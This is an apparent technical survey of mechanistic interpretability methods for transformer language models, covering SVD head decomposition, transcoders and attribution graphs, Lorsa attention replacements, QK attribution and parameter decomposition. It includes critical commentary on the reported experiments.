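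The other two name movers have directions with similar roles. In head 9.9, direction 16 gives a repeated name a score 2.31 points lower than its first mention. After division by 8, this lowers the head's relative attention to the repetition by about a quarter. In head 10.0, direction 20 favours the indirect object in 54 to 59% of cases. Ahmad and colleagues interpret this as a partial bias towards the right answer, but chance would give 50% if the comparison is between the two names in the sentence.

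Some roles also occur more than once in a single head. For example, two directions of head 9.9 detect the first token, as do two directions of head 10.0. Such repetition is more likely if the decomposition has split one function into perpendicular pieces than if each singular direction is a separate function. The team notes that the method is also limited because its masks can scale the singular vectors but not rotate them. If the useful direction lies halfway between two singular vectors, the method has to keep both.

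### Changing "he" to "she"

The evidence for OV directions includes an actual intervention. Let $z$ be a head's attention-weighted average of its inputs, including the constant 1. The head then writes

$$h = \sum_k \sigma_k\, (v_k^\top z)\, u_k.$$

The unembedding turns each writing vector $u_k$ into a fixed list of token scores, which Ahmad and colleagues call a logit receptor. The input changes only the number $v_k^\top z$, which the head multiplies by this list before adding it to the logits, so it sets both the sign and the strength of the effect. One receptor in head 10.9 favours "her" and "she". Its activation averages −0.273 in "he" prompts and +0.652 in "she" prompts.

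The team replaced the activations of the high-mask gender directions with their averages for the opposite gender, multiplied the resulting changes by an amplification factor, and added the scaled changes to the final residual stream. The logit difference below is the correct pronoun's logit minus the opposite pronoun's logit. The flip rates count only prompts for which the model originally chose the correct pronoun.

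| Amplification | "he" prompts, logit difference | Changed to "she" | "she" prompts, logit difference | Changed to "he" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | +2.53 | – | +2.84 | – |
| 1 | −1.10 | 83.5% | +1.01 | 4.7% |
| 2 | −3.82 | 100% | −1.73 | 67.0% |
| 5 | −11.80 | 100% | −9.87 | 100% |
| 20 | −42.31 | 100% | −40.82 | 100% |

Ahmad and colleagues report that the intervention flips pronouns with perfect accuracy, but it does so both ways only when they amplify it. A large enough multiple of any vector that favours "she" over "he" will make the model choose "she", so the results at high amplification are weak evidence about the original computation. The results at an amplification factor of 1 are informative because the singular directions then carry the signal they would typically carry in the opposite prompt. At that factor, the intervention usually flips the pronoun one way but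 rarely the other.

The asymmetry seems to come from a constant shift of about 0.9 towards "she" in the modified logits, rather than from the swap. Raising the factor from 1 to 2 changes the logit difference by 2.7 in both sets of prompts. Extrapolating linearly back to a factor of 0 should give the values without intervention, but it gives about +1.6 and +3.8. The interventions on masculine or feminine directions alone show the same shift, which Ahmad and colleagues do not explain.

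Without it, the swap would move both sets by about 2.7 logits and leave the two pronouns nearly level. The two kinds of prompt differ by about 5.4 logits on average, so a small number of directions in a few late heads directly account for roughly half of the difference. No single group of them is enough, since swapping only the masculine directions flips 8.9% of "he" prompts at normal strength, and swapping only the feminine ones flips 2.8% of "she" prompts.

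The team added the change after the last layer, so the experiment measures only the directions' direct effect on the logits. In an intact model, a signal from layer 9 can also affect the heads and MLP layers above it. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that their method, which decomposes each matrix separately, may hide behaviour that depends on interactions between components. They also say they have no formal justification for assuming that singular directions correspond to meaningful subroutines.

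### Beyond GPT-2 small

Ahmad and colleagues tested only GPT-2 small and did not establish whether the method works on larger models or harder tasks. As of October 2026, nobody seems to have published a replication of the masking experiment on a larger model. In *SVD as a Fast Interpretability Method for Transformers*, Xue and Andrzejak (2026) decompose MLP weights and measure how much individual directions contribute to predictions, but they also use models from the GPT-2 family.

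The closest test on a larger model comes from Sanyal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *SVD-Attention*, who removed QK directions from seven pretrained models, including Llama-2-7B. They don't learn masks. Instead, they run the model on sample text and give each direction an importance score,

$$I_k = \sigma_k \sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(u_k^\top x)\,\mathrm{Var}(v_k^\top x)},$$

where the variances are taken across tokens. A direction along which all attended tokens have the same value cannot affect where the head attends, and the formula gives it an importance of zero even if its singular value is large.

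Sanyal and colleagues kept an average of 29 of the 64 directions per head in the last four layers of RoBERTa-base, a 12-layer model, and its score on a question-answering benchmark fell only from 83.01 to 82.85. Removing directions from layers 4 to 7 was much more harmful. On a second benchmark, the score fell from 70.81 to 59.77 when they ranked directions by importance, and to 20.73 when they ranked them by singular value alone, even though this kept about ten more directions per head. This confirms in another model that singular values poorly predict which directions matter.

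A light version of the procedure reduced Llama-2-7B's accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, from 45.30% to 44.65% when applied to layers 8 to 11, and to 40.85% when applied to layers 4 to 7. Llama-2-7B uses RoPE, so the unrotated QK matrix that the team decomposed only approximates what the head computes.

These results support the idea that heads in larger models leave some of their capacity unused, at least on the tested tasks. RoBERTa's 29 directions are many more than the 6 or so that IOI would need per QK matrix. This is unsurprising because real questions vary much more than IOI sentences. But Sanyal and colleagues do not investigate what the remaining directions do, so their study cannot show whether one head contains several mechanisms.

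In *Finding Usable Weight Mechanisms with Tiled SVD*, Manvi and Tajreen (2026) studied Gemma-2-2B, a Google model with 26 layers. They cut each weight matrix into blocks of columns and decomposed the blocks separately. They then measured the average share of a layer's output that lies along each direction, minus the share for a random direction. For the attention output matrix of layer 6, this difference was 0.346 for directions from the blocks and 0.097 for directions from the whole matrix. They conclude that decomposing the whole matrix at once misses local structure.

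However, the measure favours the blocks. With the default settings, each method gets eight directions for this matrix. Directions from the whole matrix are perpendicular, so their shares of the output cannot overlap and cannot average more than one eighth, or 0.125. Directions from different blocks can overlap, so the measure can count the same part of the output more than once. The gap is therefore weak evidence that the blocks find better units, but it does show that where a matrix is cut changes which singular directions result, even with the same model weights.

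## Learned replacements for attention and MLP layers

Singular value decomposition can return only perpendicular directions, and no more of them than the rank of the matrix. Another approach is to train a second network to imitate a whole layer and treat the parts of that network as the finer units. Researchers can give the second network as many parts as they like and train it so that only a few are active at a time. But these parts belong to the imitation, so researchers need separate evidence that the original layer works the same way.

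### Transcoders and cross-layer transcoders

A transcoder stands in for one MLP layer. It reads the same residual stream vector $x$ as the layer and predicts the layer's output $m$:

$$a = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\, x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat m = W_{\text{dec}}\, a + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

Each entry of $a$ is the activity of one feature. Training minimises the squared error $\lVert \hat m - m \rVert^2$ plus a penalty on active features. A transcoder has the same equations as an ordinary MLP layer, but it has many more neurons, and few are active at once. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) notes that a transcoder, unlike an SAE, imitates what the layer does to its input. A transcoder feature can therefore represent a step in a computation, from something the layer reads to something it writes.

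Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, use a version called a cross-layer transcoder. A feature in layer $\ell'$ reads the residual stream at that layer, but it can contribute to the predicted MLP output of that layer and every later one:

$$a^{\ell} = \mathrm{JumpReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}\, x^{\ell}), \qquad \hat m^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell' \le \ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}.$$

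JumpReLU sets values below a threshold to zero and leaves the others unchanged. The loss covers all layers together:

$$\sum_{\ell} \lVert \hat m^{\ell} - m^{\ell} \rVert^2 \;+\; \lambda \sum_{\ell}\sum_i \tanh\!\big(c\, \lVert W_{\text{dec},i}^{\ell} \rVert\, a_i^{\ell}\big),$$

where $W_{\text{dec},i}^{\ell}$ collects everything that feature $i$ of layer $\ell$ writes. The function tanh rises steeply from zero and then levels off at 1, so a feature pays for being active but pays little extra for being very active.

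Ameisen and colleagues trained cross-layer transcoders with up to 10 million features on an 18-layer model and up to 30 million on Claude Haiku 3.5. They tested the largest transcoder for the 18-layer model by replacing the output of every MLP layer with the transcoder's predictions, while leaving the attention layers running. The resulting model agreed with the original on the most likely next token in 50% of cases. The test excluded easy tokens by using only those that the original predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence. This is a respectable result for replacing every MLP layer at once, but the two models disagree too often for one to simply replace the other.

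### Attribution graphs

For a single prompt, researchers can remove the disagreement by adding back whatever the transcoder missed. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) describes the procedure for transcoders that each cover one layer:

1. Run the original model on the prompt and record the output of every MLP layer.
2. Replace each MLP layer with its transcoder, plus an error term equal to the difference between the real output and the transcoder's prediction.
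3. Fix the attention patterns and the scaling factors of the normalisation steps at the values they had in this run.

This "local replacement model" gives exactly the original output, but only on this prompt, because the error terms come from it. The third step makes everything between two transcoder features linear. The influence of a source feature $s$ on a later target feature $t$ is then a single number,

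$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t},$$

where $a_s$ is the source's activity and $w_{s \to t}$ adds up every route from what $s$ writes to what $t$ reads, through the OV matrices of heads and through the residual stream. If $a_s = 4$ and $w_{s\to t} = 0.5$, then $s$ adds 2 to the target's input. The input of each feature, before its threshold, is the sum of its incoming edges.

An attribution graph displays these numbers. Its nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the error terms and the output logits. Even a short prompt can have millions of edges, so Ameisen and colleagues keep only the nodes and edges with the most influence on the output. Their usual settings remove about nine in ten nodes and reduce the explained behaviour by 20%.

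In one example, the 18-layer model completes the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". In the graph, features for "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" each activate features that promote the word's first letter in the right position. These first-letter features then activate features that promote "DAG".

The word "National" has almost no influence in this graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it mainly affects where heads attend, which the graph cannot show because the third step fixed the attention patterns. The graph shows that information moved from one position to another, but not why a head attended to the source position. Each edge also sums the contributions of all heads, so it does not show which heads carried the information.

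### Same output by a different route

A local replacement model reproduces the original model's output by construction, so the match is not evidence that the replacement is mechanistically faithful. Mechanistic faithfulness is the degree to which a description matches how the model computes its output, as well as the output itself.

A cross-layer transcoder could reproduce the original model's outputs while skipping one of its steps. Suppose the original's fifth MLP layer writes a "Dallas" signal, and the sixth reads it and writes "Texas". Two transcoders that each cover one layer would need two active features. A cross-layer transcoder can use a single feature in layer 5 that writes "Dallas" into the fifth output and "Texas" directly into the sixth. The reconstruction is equally good and the sparsity penalty is lower, so training favours the shortcut. The graph then shows one step instead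 of the model's two. If someone erased the "Dallas" signal between the layers, the original would stop writing "Texas", but the cross-layer feature would still write it.

Interventions can expose such differences. Ameisen and colleagues changed the strength of features in the original model and checked whether later features and the output responded as the graph predicted. The results generally matched the graphs in direction and kind, with some deviations. This supports the steps they tested, but not every edge in a graph with thousands of edges.

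The usual summary scores for these graphs give the share of influence that flows through features instead of error terms. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) compared four kinds of transcoder on 100 prompts, and the kind with the largest reconstruction error came second on one of these scores. The paper attributes this to that transcoder's 452 active features per token, compared with a budget of 360 for the best-scoring kind, because more features provide more paths for influence. A description can therefore score higher because it is less sparse, without being more accurate.

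*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) argues that many transcoder features are "neurons in disguise". Where that is true, the original layer clearly contains the feature, but the transcoder adds little beyond what the layer's neurons already offered. This fits the advice of Arora and colleagues to study neurons first.

### Low-Rank Sparse Attention

An attention layer is harder to imitate than an MLP layer because it moves information between positions. The multitoken transcoder that Jermyn and colleagues built avoided half of this problem by reusing the original heads' attention patterns. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes Low-Rank Sparse Attention, or Lorsa, which learns its own attention patterns and is designed to replace a whole attention layer with thousands of very small heads.

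A Lorsa head computes queries, keys and attention weights in the normal way, but it can move only one number. It reads that number from each position with a vector $w_v$ and takes the attention-weighted sum:

$$z_i^{h} = \sum_j A_{ij}^{h}\, \big(w_v^{h} \cdot x_j\big).$$

At each position, only the $K$ heads with the largest $z$ write to the residual stream, each along its own fixed vector $w_o$:

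$$\mathrm{Lorsa}(x)_i = \sum_{h \,\in\, \text{top } K} z_i^{h}\, w_o^{h}.$$

Training minimises the mean squared difference between this output and the original attention layer's output on the same input. He and colleagues trained replacements for every layer of Pythia-160M and Llama 3.1 8B, using text from a pool of 800 million tokens for each model.

| Per layer | Pythia-160M | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
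| Original heads | 12 | 32 |
| Lorsa heads | about 6,000 | about 32,000 |
| Sets of query and key weights in Lorsa | 96 | 256 |
| Lorsa heads active per token | 64 | 128 |
| Parameters, original | 2.25 million | 64 million |
| Parameters, Lorsa | 18 million | 512 million |

In a comparison of training settings, the standard version left 11.3% of the variance in one layer's attention output unexplained. Always predicting the average output would leave 100%. Errors can build up when several replacements run in sequence.

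Lorsa's error is generally larger than an SAE's on the same layer, as expected, since an SAE receives the activations it has to reconstruct. The two methods tend to fail on the same tokens, and their errors point in related directions. He and colleagues suggest that both miss the same kind of structure, perhaps very rare features or parts of the computation that are not sparse.

### What the small heads do

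Many Lorsa heads look like narrower versions of known attention heads. In Pythia-160M, some perform induction only for last names, for abbreviations, for Italian text or after "and" and "with". One performs it only for the word "you", after tokens such as "thank".

Another Lorsa head attends to the previous number in a sequence and predicts the next one. Gould and colleagues had found that the original successor heads also form acronyms, copy tokens and compare numbers, but in Lorsa, other heads handle abbreviations. In the 2026 version of the paper, He and colleagues also describe "subtoken induction heads", which work on characters instead of whole tokens.

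In Llama 3.1 8B, He and colleagues found a family of heads for arithmetic. For the prompt "36+62=", six of them bring the two numbers to the last position, three for each number:

| Number | Condition 1 | Condition 2 | Condition 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36 | between 27 and 43 | last digit 4, 5 or 6 | last digit 6, 7 or 8 |
| 62 | between 55 and 99 | between 38 and 63 | last digit 2 |

No single condition identifies a number, but only 36 satisfies all three conditions in the top row, and only 62 satisfies all those in the bottom row. Even these small units don't always have a simple description. One related head responds in additions when the second number ends in 4, but in multiplications when that number is 4, 24 or 40. In ordinary text, one of its strongest responses is to the "4" in a football team's 4-4-2 formation.

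In a broader test of interpretability, GPT-4o wrote a description of each unit from examples, then used it to predict the unit's behaviour on other text. In 24 comparisons across the layers of Pythia-160M, Lorsa heads scored significantly higher than SAE features in six and significantly lower in three, with no significant difference in the other 15. Lorsa heads are therefore about as easy to describe as SAE features, and they also have their own attention patterns.

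He and colleagues located several of the heads by path patching. This method shows that each head's output matters for the task, but it cannot show that the original layer produces the same signal through a corresponding small mechanism.

### How much Lorsa's form decides

Lorsa heads are narrow partly because of their design. An induction head has to copy thousands of different tokens, but a Lorsa head can move only one number along one direction, so Lorsa has to represent induction as many heads. Finding a separate Lorsa head for "you" is therefore weak evidence that the original model has a separate mechanism for "you".

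An earlier replacement layer at Anthropic used a different criterion. Jermyn and colleagues trained a wide attention layer to imitate an original one. They applied the same complexity measure to the QK and OV matrices and penalised the product of the two values. In theory, this penalty puts unrelated skip-trigrams into separate heads but keeps induction in one head that uses many dimensions in both matrices. The team found heads for particular skip-trigrams and heads that seemed to perform induction, but the results were messy, probably because of problems with the training. Even if both methods worked perfectly on the same layer, they would divide its induction behaviour differently.

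Lorsa's queries and keys stay close to those of the original attention heads. In Pythia-160M, each group of 64 Lorsa heads shares one set of query and key weights, and performance fell sharply when He and colleagues used fewer query and key dimensions than the original heads have. They acknowledge that such a group is almost an original head whose value dimensions have become sparse. Lorsa therefore divides the information a head moves much more finely than the head's attention pattern. He and colleagues list this as a major limitation because it is unclear whether heads that share queries and keys can be understood separately.

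The team also tried fixing the query and key weights to those of the original heads, so that each Lorsa head could use only an original attention pattern. The unexplained variance rose from 11.3% to 12.4%, and He and colleagues conclude that Lorsa normally learns patterns that the original heads lack. But the difference is small, so most of the fit does not depend on new patterns. Restricting each feature of the multitoken transcoder to one head had seemed to do more harm, but Jermyn and colleagues measured the harm by counting extra active features. The two results may be compatible, because the last few points of accuracy can require many extra features.

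He and colleagues estimated how much each original attention head in Pythia-160M contributes to each Lorsa head's output. For each Lorsa head, they counted the fewest original heads that together account for more than 90% of that output. According to the main text, about 25% of Lorsa heads are spread over several original heads. In the appendix's more detailed analysis, the share is about half. About a quarter of Lorsa heads come mainly from two original heads, an eighth from three and an eighth from more than three, while the remaining half come mainly from one. These shares depend on the 90% threshold, since a Lorsa head that gets 89% of its output from one original head counts as spread over at least two.

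This is better evidence for distributed attention computation than for attention superposition, which He and colleagues take it to support. The "you" head, for example, draws almost equally on heads 5.0 and 5.7, but each of these performs induction on its own, so it is not the kind of example Luger and colleagues asked for. The count of 6,000 Lorsa heads cannot show that the layer has more than 12 attention behaviours either, because the team chose that number in advance and most of the heads turned out to be inactive.

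*Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2025) links the inactive units to the low effective rank of attention outputs. Effective rank is high when activations vary about equally in all directions and low when most of the variation lies in a few. It was about 60% of the number of dimensions for attention outputs, compared with about 90% for MLP outputs and the residual stream. A unit initialized in a random direction can therefore point partly along directions in which attention outputs barely vary. When the researchers initialized the Lorsa heads within the directions that the original heads use, and copied the original query and key weights, far fewer heads were inactive and reconstruction improved. They caution that they have shown only a correlation between low rank and inactive units.

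### Attention scores as sums over feature pairs

Anthropic researchers later took an approach that keeps the model's own attention weights. In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) call it QK attribution. The method writes the activation at each position as a sum of SAE features, a constant bias and an error, then expands an attention score into contributions from pairs of features. This works because the score is bilinear, meaning that it is linear in the activation at either position when the other is held fixed. Luger and colleagues later applied the same expansion to the head that attends to relevant content.

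Take a hypothetical head that has to pick the right option in a multiple-choice question. The attending token has the features "must choose an option", at strength 2, and "reply in a conversation", at strength 1. The correct option has the features "text of an option", at strength 3, and "correct answer", at strength 1. Each term is the product of the two strengths and the number $f_a^\top W_{QK}\, g_b$, which says how strongly the head matches the two features:

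| | "text of an option" (3) | "correct answer" (1) |
|---|---|---|
| "must choose an option" (2) | 2 × 3 × 1 = 6 | 2 × 1 × 1.5 = 3 |
| "reply in a conversation" (1) | 1 × 3 × (−0.5) = −1.5 | 1 × 1 × 1 = 1 |

The score is 6 + 3 − 1.5 + 1 = 8.5. The largest term pairs "must choose an option" with "text of an option", but it does not explain why the head attends more to this option than to a wrong one. A wrong option also has the feature "text of an option", so it gets the same 6 and −1.5, for a score of 4.5. The difference of 4 comes entirely from the two terms in the "correct answer" column. If these scores enter the softmax, the head gives the correct option about 55 times as much attention as the wrong one.

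Kamath and colleagues acknowledge that their method explains only the score of each position, while attention results from competition between positions. Finding the terms that decide this competition still takes manual inspection. Franco and Crovella's relative attention addresses the same problem.

The terms add up to the attention score for any choice of features, even random ones, because the error terms include whatever the features miss. A correct sum is therefore not evidence that the model uses those features. One advantage of QK attribution over Lorsa is that it keeps the model's original QK matrix, so only the description of the residual stream comes from a learned dictionary. To test that description, researchers have to change a feature and check whether attention changes as the description predicts.

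### Assigning edges to heads

An explanation of a head's attention is useful only if we know what the head contributed to the output. In a graph built from transcoders, an edge can cross many layers. At each layer of GPT-2 small, the signal can go through one of 12 heads or bypass them all, so an edge that crosses three layers has 13³ = 2,197 possible routes.

Kamath and colleagues avoid this by training an SAE on the residual stream at every layer and drawing edges only between neighbouring layers. Such an edge has a part that goes through attention, a part that goes through the MLP layer and a part that stays in the residual stream. If the source feature at position $s$ has activity $a_s$ and direction $v_s$, and the target feature at position $t$ has activity $a_t$ and direction $v_t$, the attention part is

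$$\sum_h a_s\, a_t\, \big(v_t^\top W_{OV}^{(h)}\, v_s\big)\, A_{ts}^{(h)}.$$

Each term is the contribution of one head. A head contributes a lot only if it attends from $t$ to $s$ and its OV matrix turns the source feature into something like the target. The drawback of this approach is that edges through MLP layers are no longer linear, so they may hold only for the prompt in question. The team accepted this because placing attention features between transcoders led to larger errors, which dominated the graphs.

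OpenMOSS, the Fudan University research team that includes Lorsa's developers, builds "complete replacement models" that use transcoders for the MLP layers and Lorsa for the attention layers. Lorsa's small heads therefore become nodes of the graph. Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* offers such graphs for Alibaba's Qwen3-1.7B model and lists the feature pairs that contribute most to each Lorsa head's attention.

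Even a single edge can involve many heads. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) reports that, for the prompt "The opposite of 'large' is", one edge involved more than forty heads in an ordinary model and five in a model given extra training to make its attention sparse. On average, the sparse model needed 3.4 times fewer heads than ordinary GPT-2 to account for 90% of an edge. The extra training produces a different model that is simpler to study, so it doesn't explain how the original model used its heads.

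### Case studies in Claude Haiku 3.5

Kamath and colleagues applied their method to prompts that earlier attribution graphs had left unexplained. One prompt was "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which the model completes with "Sally". The earlier graph had an edge directly from "Sally" to the output, so it showed that the model copied the name but not how the model found it.

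The new analysis found two steps. Early heads attend from "Sally" to the preceding "Aunt", mainly because a "first name" feature matches a feature for titles that precede names. These heads add a "name of an aunt or uncle" feature at "Sally". Later heads attend from the second "Aunt" to "Sally" because their queries match features for names in general and for names of aunts and uncles in particular. Removing the "name of an aunt or uncle" feature from the keys of the most important heads made the model predict generic aunt names instead of "Sally". This required intervening on roughly 3–10% of the model's heads, perhaps because other heads compensated.

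With "Aunt Mary Sue" in place of "Aunt Sally", "Mary" matched a feature for the token after "Mary", and the features for aunts and uncles on both sides matched each other. These two kinds of match contributed almost independently. No single pair of directions can represent this pattern, which is one reason why Lorsa needs many query and key dimensions and why Jermyn and colleagues struggled to rebuild attention patterns from pairs of single directions.

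In the French prompt *Le contraire de "petit" est "*, the important heads respond to an "opposite" feature on the query side and to adjectives on the key side. Weakening the "opposite" feature made the model predict "petit" or near-synonyms such as "faible" instead of "grand".

For a multiple-choice question about the end of World War II, the heads that carried the letter "B" to the answer responded to a "correct answer" feature on the tokens of option B. They responded to this feature to some extent on any text, and more strongly when the model had to choose an option. Suppressing the feature on option B and adding it to another option changed the answer. The team could not determine how the model computes the feature, because error terms hid the inputs from other tokens.

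Kamath and colleagues also studied how a model answers a yes-or-no question about whether a banana is yellow. "Concordance heads" attend from the colour to "banana" when the two fit, and "discordance heads" do so when they clash. The researchers had expected the model to work out the banana's colour and compare it with the stated one, but they found no clear evidence that it does. The inputs from the "banana" token were similar for "yellow" and "red", but different heads carried them, so a graph that adds up all heads could not have revealed the mechanism. Strengthening one "red" feature and weakening one "yellow" feature in these heads' queries shifted attention from the concordance heads to the discordance heads and changed the answer from "Yes" to "No". The same heads also seem to check sums such as 18+5=23.

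The eigenvalues of the QK matrices, which can be computed without learned features, also support this account. They are mostly positive in the concordance heads and mostly negative in the discordance heads. If the query and key both lie along an eigenvector, the sign of its eigenvalue determines whether the match raises or lowers the score, so the weights themselves tend to produce higher scores for matches in concordance heads and for mismatches in discordance heads. Here, analysing feature pairs leads to a description of whole heads, each with one fairly abstract job, though Kamath and colleagues have yet to establish which properties these heads can compare.

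## Splitting the weights into rank-one pieces

Parameter decomposition divides the model's existing weights into pieces, whereas transcoders and Lorsa layers have their own weights. The same architecture can therefore run with any selection of the pieces as its weights, and a piece can span several heads.

Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) explain the idea in *Interpretability in Parameter Space* using a model that stores the fact that the sky is blue. The relevant weights may be scattered over many neurons and layers, but if we write all the model's weights as one long vector, the fact corresponds to a single direction in the space of such vectors. Changing the weights along this direction changes the output on text that needs the fact, but we should be able to remove that part of the weights without affecting the output on any other text.

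### From gradient estimates to random ablation

Braun and colleagues, then at Apollo Research, published the first version of the method in January 2025 and called it attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD). It divides the weight vector into components that have to meet three requirements. They must sum to the original weights, the model should need as few of them as possible on any input, and each one should be simple, which means that it spans few layers and has low rank. Training repeats these steps:

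1. Run the original network and use gradients to estimate how much each component contributed to the output.
2. Keep the components with the largest estimates, up to a number fixed in advance, and run the network with only their sum as its weights.
3. Adjust the components to bring this output closer to the original, with penalties for high rank and for a sum that drifts from the original weights.

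APD recovered the expected mechanisms in three toy models, up to a small error. In one of them, 50 neurons approximately compute 100 separate functions, and APD found a component for each function.

Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, give three reasons why the method was hard to use on anything larger. Every component is as large as the whole network, so a thousand components need a thousand times the memory. The results depend heavily on how many components the researcher keeps, and nobody knows the right number for a real model. Gradients are also often a poor guide to the effect of removing a component.

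Their replacement, stochastic parameter decomposition (SPD), followed in June 2025. It writes each weight matrix as a sum of rank-one pieces, called parameter subcomponents. A 768 by 3,072 matrix has about 2.4 million entries, while a rank-one piece of it needs only 768 + 3,072 = 3,840 numbers. SPD learns a causal importance for every subcomponent on every input, instead of using gradient estimates and a fixed number of components. This value, from 0 to 1, indicates whether ablating the subcomponent on that input would leave the output unchanged. To make the values accurate, training ablates the supposedly unimportant subcomponents by random amounts and penalises any change in the output.

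SPD was more accurate than APD on the toy models. On the toy model from Elhage, Hume and colleagues, SPD's pieces pointed in almost exactly the right directions and their lengths were correct to within about 1%, while APD's were about 10% too short. SPD also worked on a model with 51 neurons spread over three layers, whereas APD had worked poorly on models with more than two.

On the model with 50 neurons and 100 functions, the two methods gave different results for the matrix that writes the neurons' results back to the residual stream. APD had split it into 100 components, roughly one per function. SPD split it into 50 pieces that the model always uses together, effectively one large component. Bushnaq and colleagues think APD's result was wrong because it kept an unsuitable number of components. They say they were originally unsure which result to expect, so the "known" mechanisms of a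 toy model can be partly a matter of judgement. When the penalty on importance was too strong, SPD also split the matrix into about one piece per function, but its errors rose. They later found that this splitting largely disappears if the training method prevents masks from falling below zero.

*Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) applied SPD to a toy transformer with induction heads and to GPT-2 small, using two sentences about the sports that Kobe Bryant and Tiger Woods play. Using so little text adds the risk that, when the task needs only a small part of the model, training writes a new computation into the unused pieces and the result no longer describes the original model. One of the paper's losses therefore masks only some of the matrices at a time, so the pieces have to work alongside the original weights.

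### How adversarial decomposition works

The current version, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), comes from Bushnaq and colleagues at Goodfire, an interpretability company. Their paper, *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, is dated April 2026 and appeared on arXiv that October. When they applied SPD to language models, they found decompositions that survived random ablations but failed badly when an optimiser chose the ablations. VPD includes such an optimiser in training.

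For each weight matrix, VPD learns reading vectors $V_c$ and writing vectors $U_c$ such that

$$W = \sum_c U_c V_c^\top + \Delta.$$

The remainder $\Delta$ makes the sum exact, but it can have any rank, so it could hide a lot of computation. VPD discourages this by penalising the remainder's size and always giving it a causal importance of zero, so that training can ablate it.

A separate network predicts the causal importances. In SPD, every subcomponent had its own tiny network, whose only input was how strongly the activation matched that subcomponent's reading vector. VPD uses one transformer that receives the inputs of all the model's weight matrices and returns an importance for every subcomponent at every token. It can use later tokens as well as earlier ones, which helps because a key may matter only if a later token attends to it. With the dimensions Bushnaq and colleagues list,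 this network has roughly 540 million parameters, about eight times as many as the language model they decomposed.

The importances set limits on the ablations. If a subcomponent has importance $g$, its mask is

$$m = g + (1-g)\,r,$$

where $r$ is a number between 0 and 1. At $g = 1$ the mask is always 1, so the subcomponent stays. At $g = 0$ the mask can take any value from 0 to 1, and at $g = 0.4$ it can take any value from 0.4 to 1. The masked matrix for that token is then $\sum_c m_c U_c V_c^\top$ plus a masked remainder. Training minimises the KL divergence between the original model's predictions and those of the masked model, and it chooses $r$ in two ways:

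- *Stochastic masks* draw every $r$ at random. At each step they apply to a random selection of the weight matrices, and the others keep their original weights.
- *Adversarial masks* use the values of $r$ that gradient ascent finds when it tries to make the divergence as large as possible. Starting this search afresh on every batch of text would be expensive, so VPD keeps the values from one batch to the next and updates them three times per training step.

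Setting every importance to 1 would keep both losses low, because it leaves almost the whole model intact. An importance minimality loss therefore penalises high importances. It sums $g^p$ over all subcomponents and averages the total over tokens, with $p$ falling from 2 to 0.4 during training. At $p = 2$, an importance of 0.1 contributes only 0.01 to the sum, which makes the early stages easy to optimise. At $p = 0.4$ it contributes 0.40, so by the end of training the loss is closer to a count of the subcomponents in use.

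This still allows one piece to do two jobs. Suppose that two computations read different vectors, $a$ and $b$, but write the same vector $u$. Their sum is $u a^\top + u b^\top = u(a+b)^\top$, which is also rank one. If the model uses each computation on 500 different tokens, a combined piece is important on 1,000 tokens and costs exactly as much as two separate pieces. Bushnaq and colleagues saw signs of such mixtures, usually with one job for strongly positive readings and an unrelated one for strongly negative readings. They therefore added a frequency minimality loss,

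$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_c s_c \log_2(1+s_c), \qquad s_c = \sum_{\text{tokens}} g_c^{\,p},$$

where $N$ is the number of tokens in the batch. Before dividing by $N$, the combined piece now costs $1{,}000 \times \log_2 1{,}001 \approx 9{,}970$, and the two separate pieces cost $2 \times 500 \times \log_2 501 \approx 8{,}970$.

However, the loss does not distinguish a piece that does two unrelated things from a piece that does one general thing. Splitting a piece that responds to a broad category into several pieces for its subcategories would also lower the loss, provided that each can be removed when the others are in use. The loss therefore partly determines how general a piece can be. Bushnaq and colleagues motivate the form of the loss by arguing from description length that a piece the model uses more often has to be stored more precisely to keep the total error small. But they arrived at this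 form largely by trial and error and say they lack a principled measure of a subcomponent's simplicity.

In the training run studied, the two minimality losses together added roughly 0.001 per active subcomponent, so a subcomponent is worth keeping active on a token only if ablating it would harm the predictions by more than that.

Each subcomponent belongs to a single matrix, but a mechanism like the one for the colour of the sky could involve several matrices. VPD can group subcomponents afterwards if they tend to be important on the same tokens, but this misses mechanisms whose parts act at different positions, such as the query and key sides of an induction head. Bushnaq and colleagues rarely grouped subcomponents because they could usually interpret them individually.

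### Why every combination has to be removable

The masks test a much stricter condition than removing all the unimportant pieces at once does. Suppose piece A adds 5 to a token's logit and piece B subtracts 5 from it.

| Piece A | Piece B | Change in the logit |
|---|---|---|
| kept | kept | 0 |
| removed | removed | 0 |
| removed | kept | −5 |
| kept | removed | +5 |

A method that only tests removing both pieces together would give each an importance of zero. VPD also tests the cases in the last two rows, so at least one importance has to rise. If both are 1, no permitted ablation changes the logit.

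The skip-trigram model shows why this requirement is sensible. When the text contains no 0, its two heads cancel each other, so removing both leaves the prediction unchanged. It would still be wrong to conclude that the model uses neither head.

Random masks would detect the pair in the table, because independent random values for A and B typically change the logit by about 2. They are much worse at detecting many small cancellations. With ten pairs, each adding and subtracting 0.5, random masks typically change the logit by only about 0.65 because the errors mostly average out, while a search that removes the positive member of every pair changes it by 5. In a control run without the adversarial loss, the masked model's predictions were worse, especially when the masks removed most of each unimportant piece.

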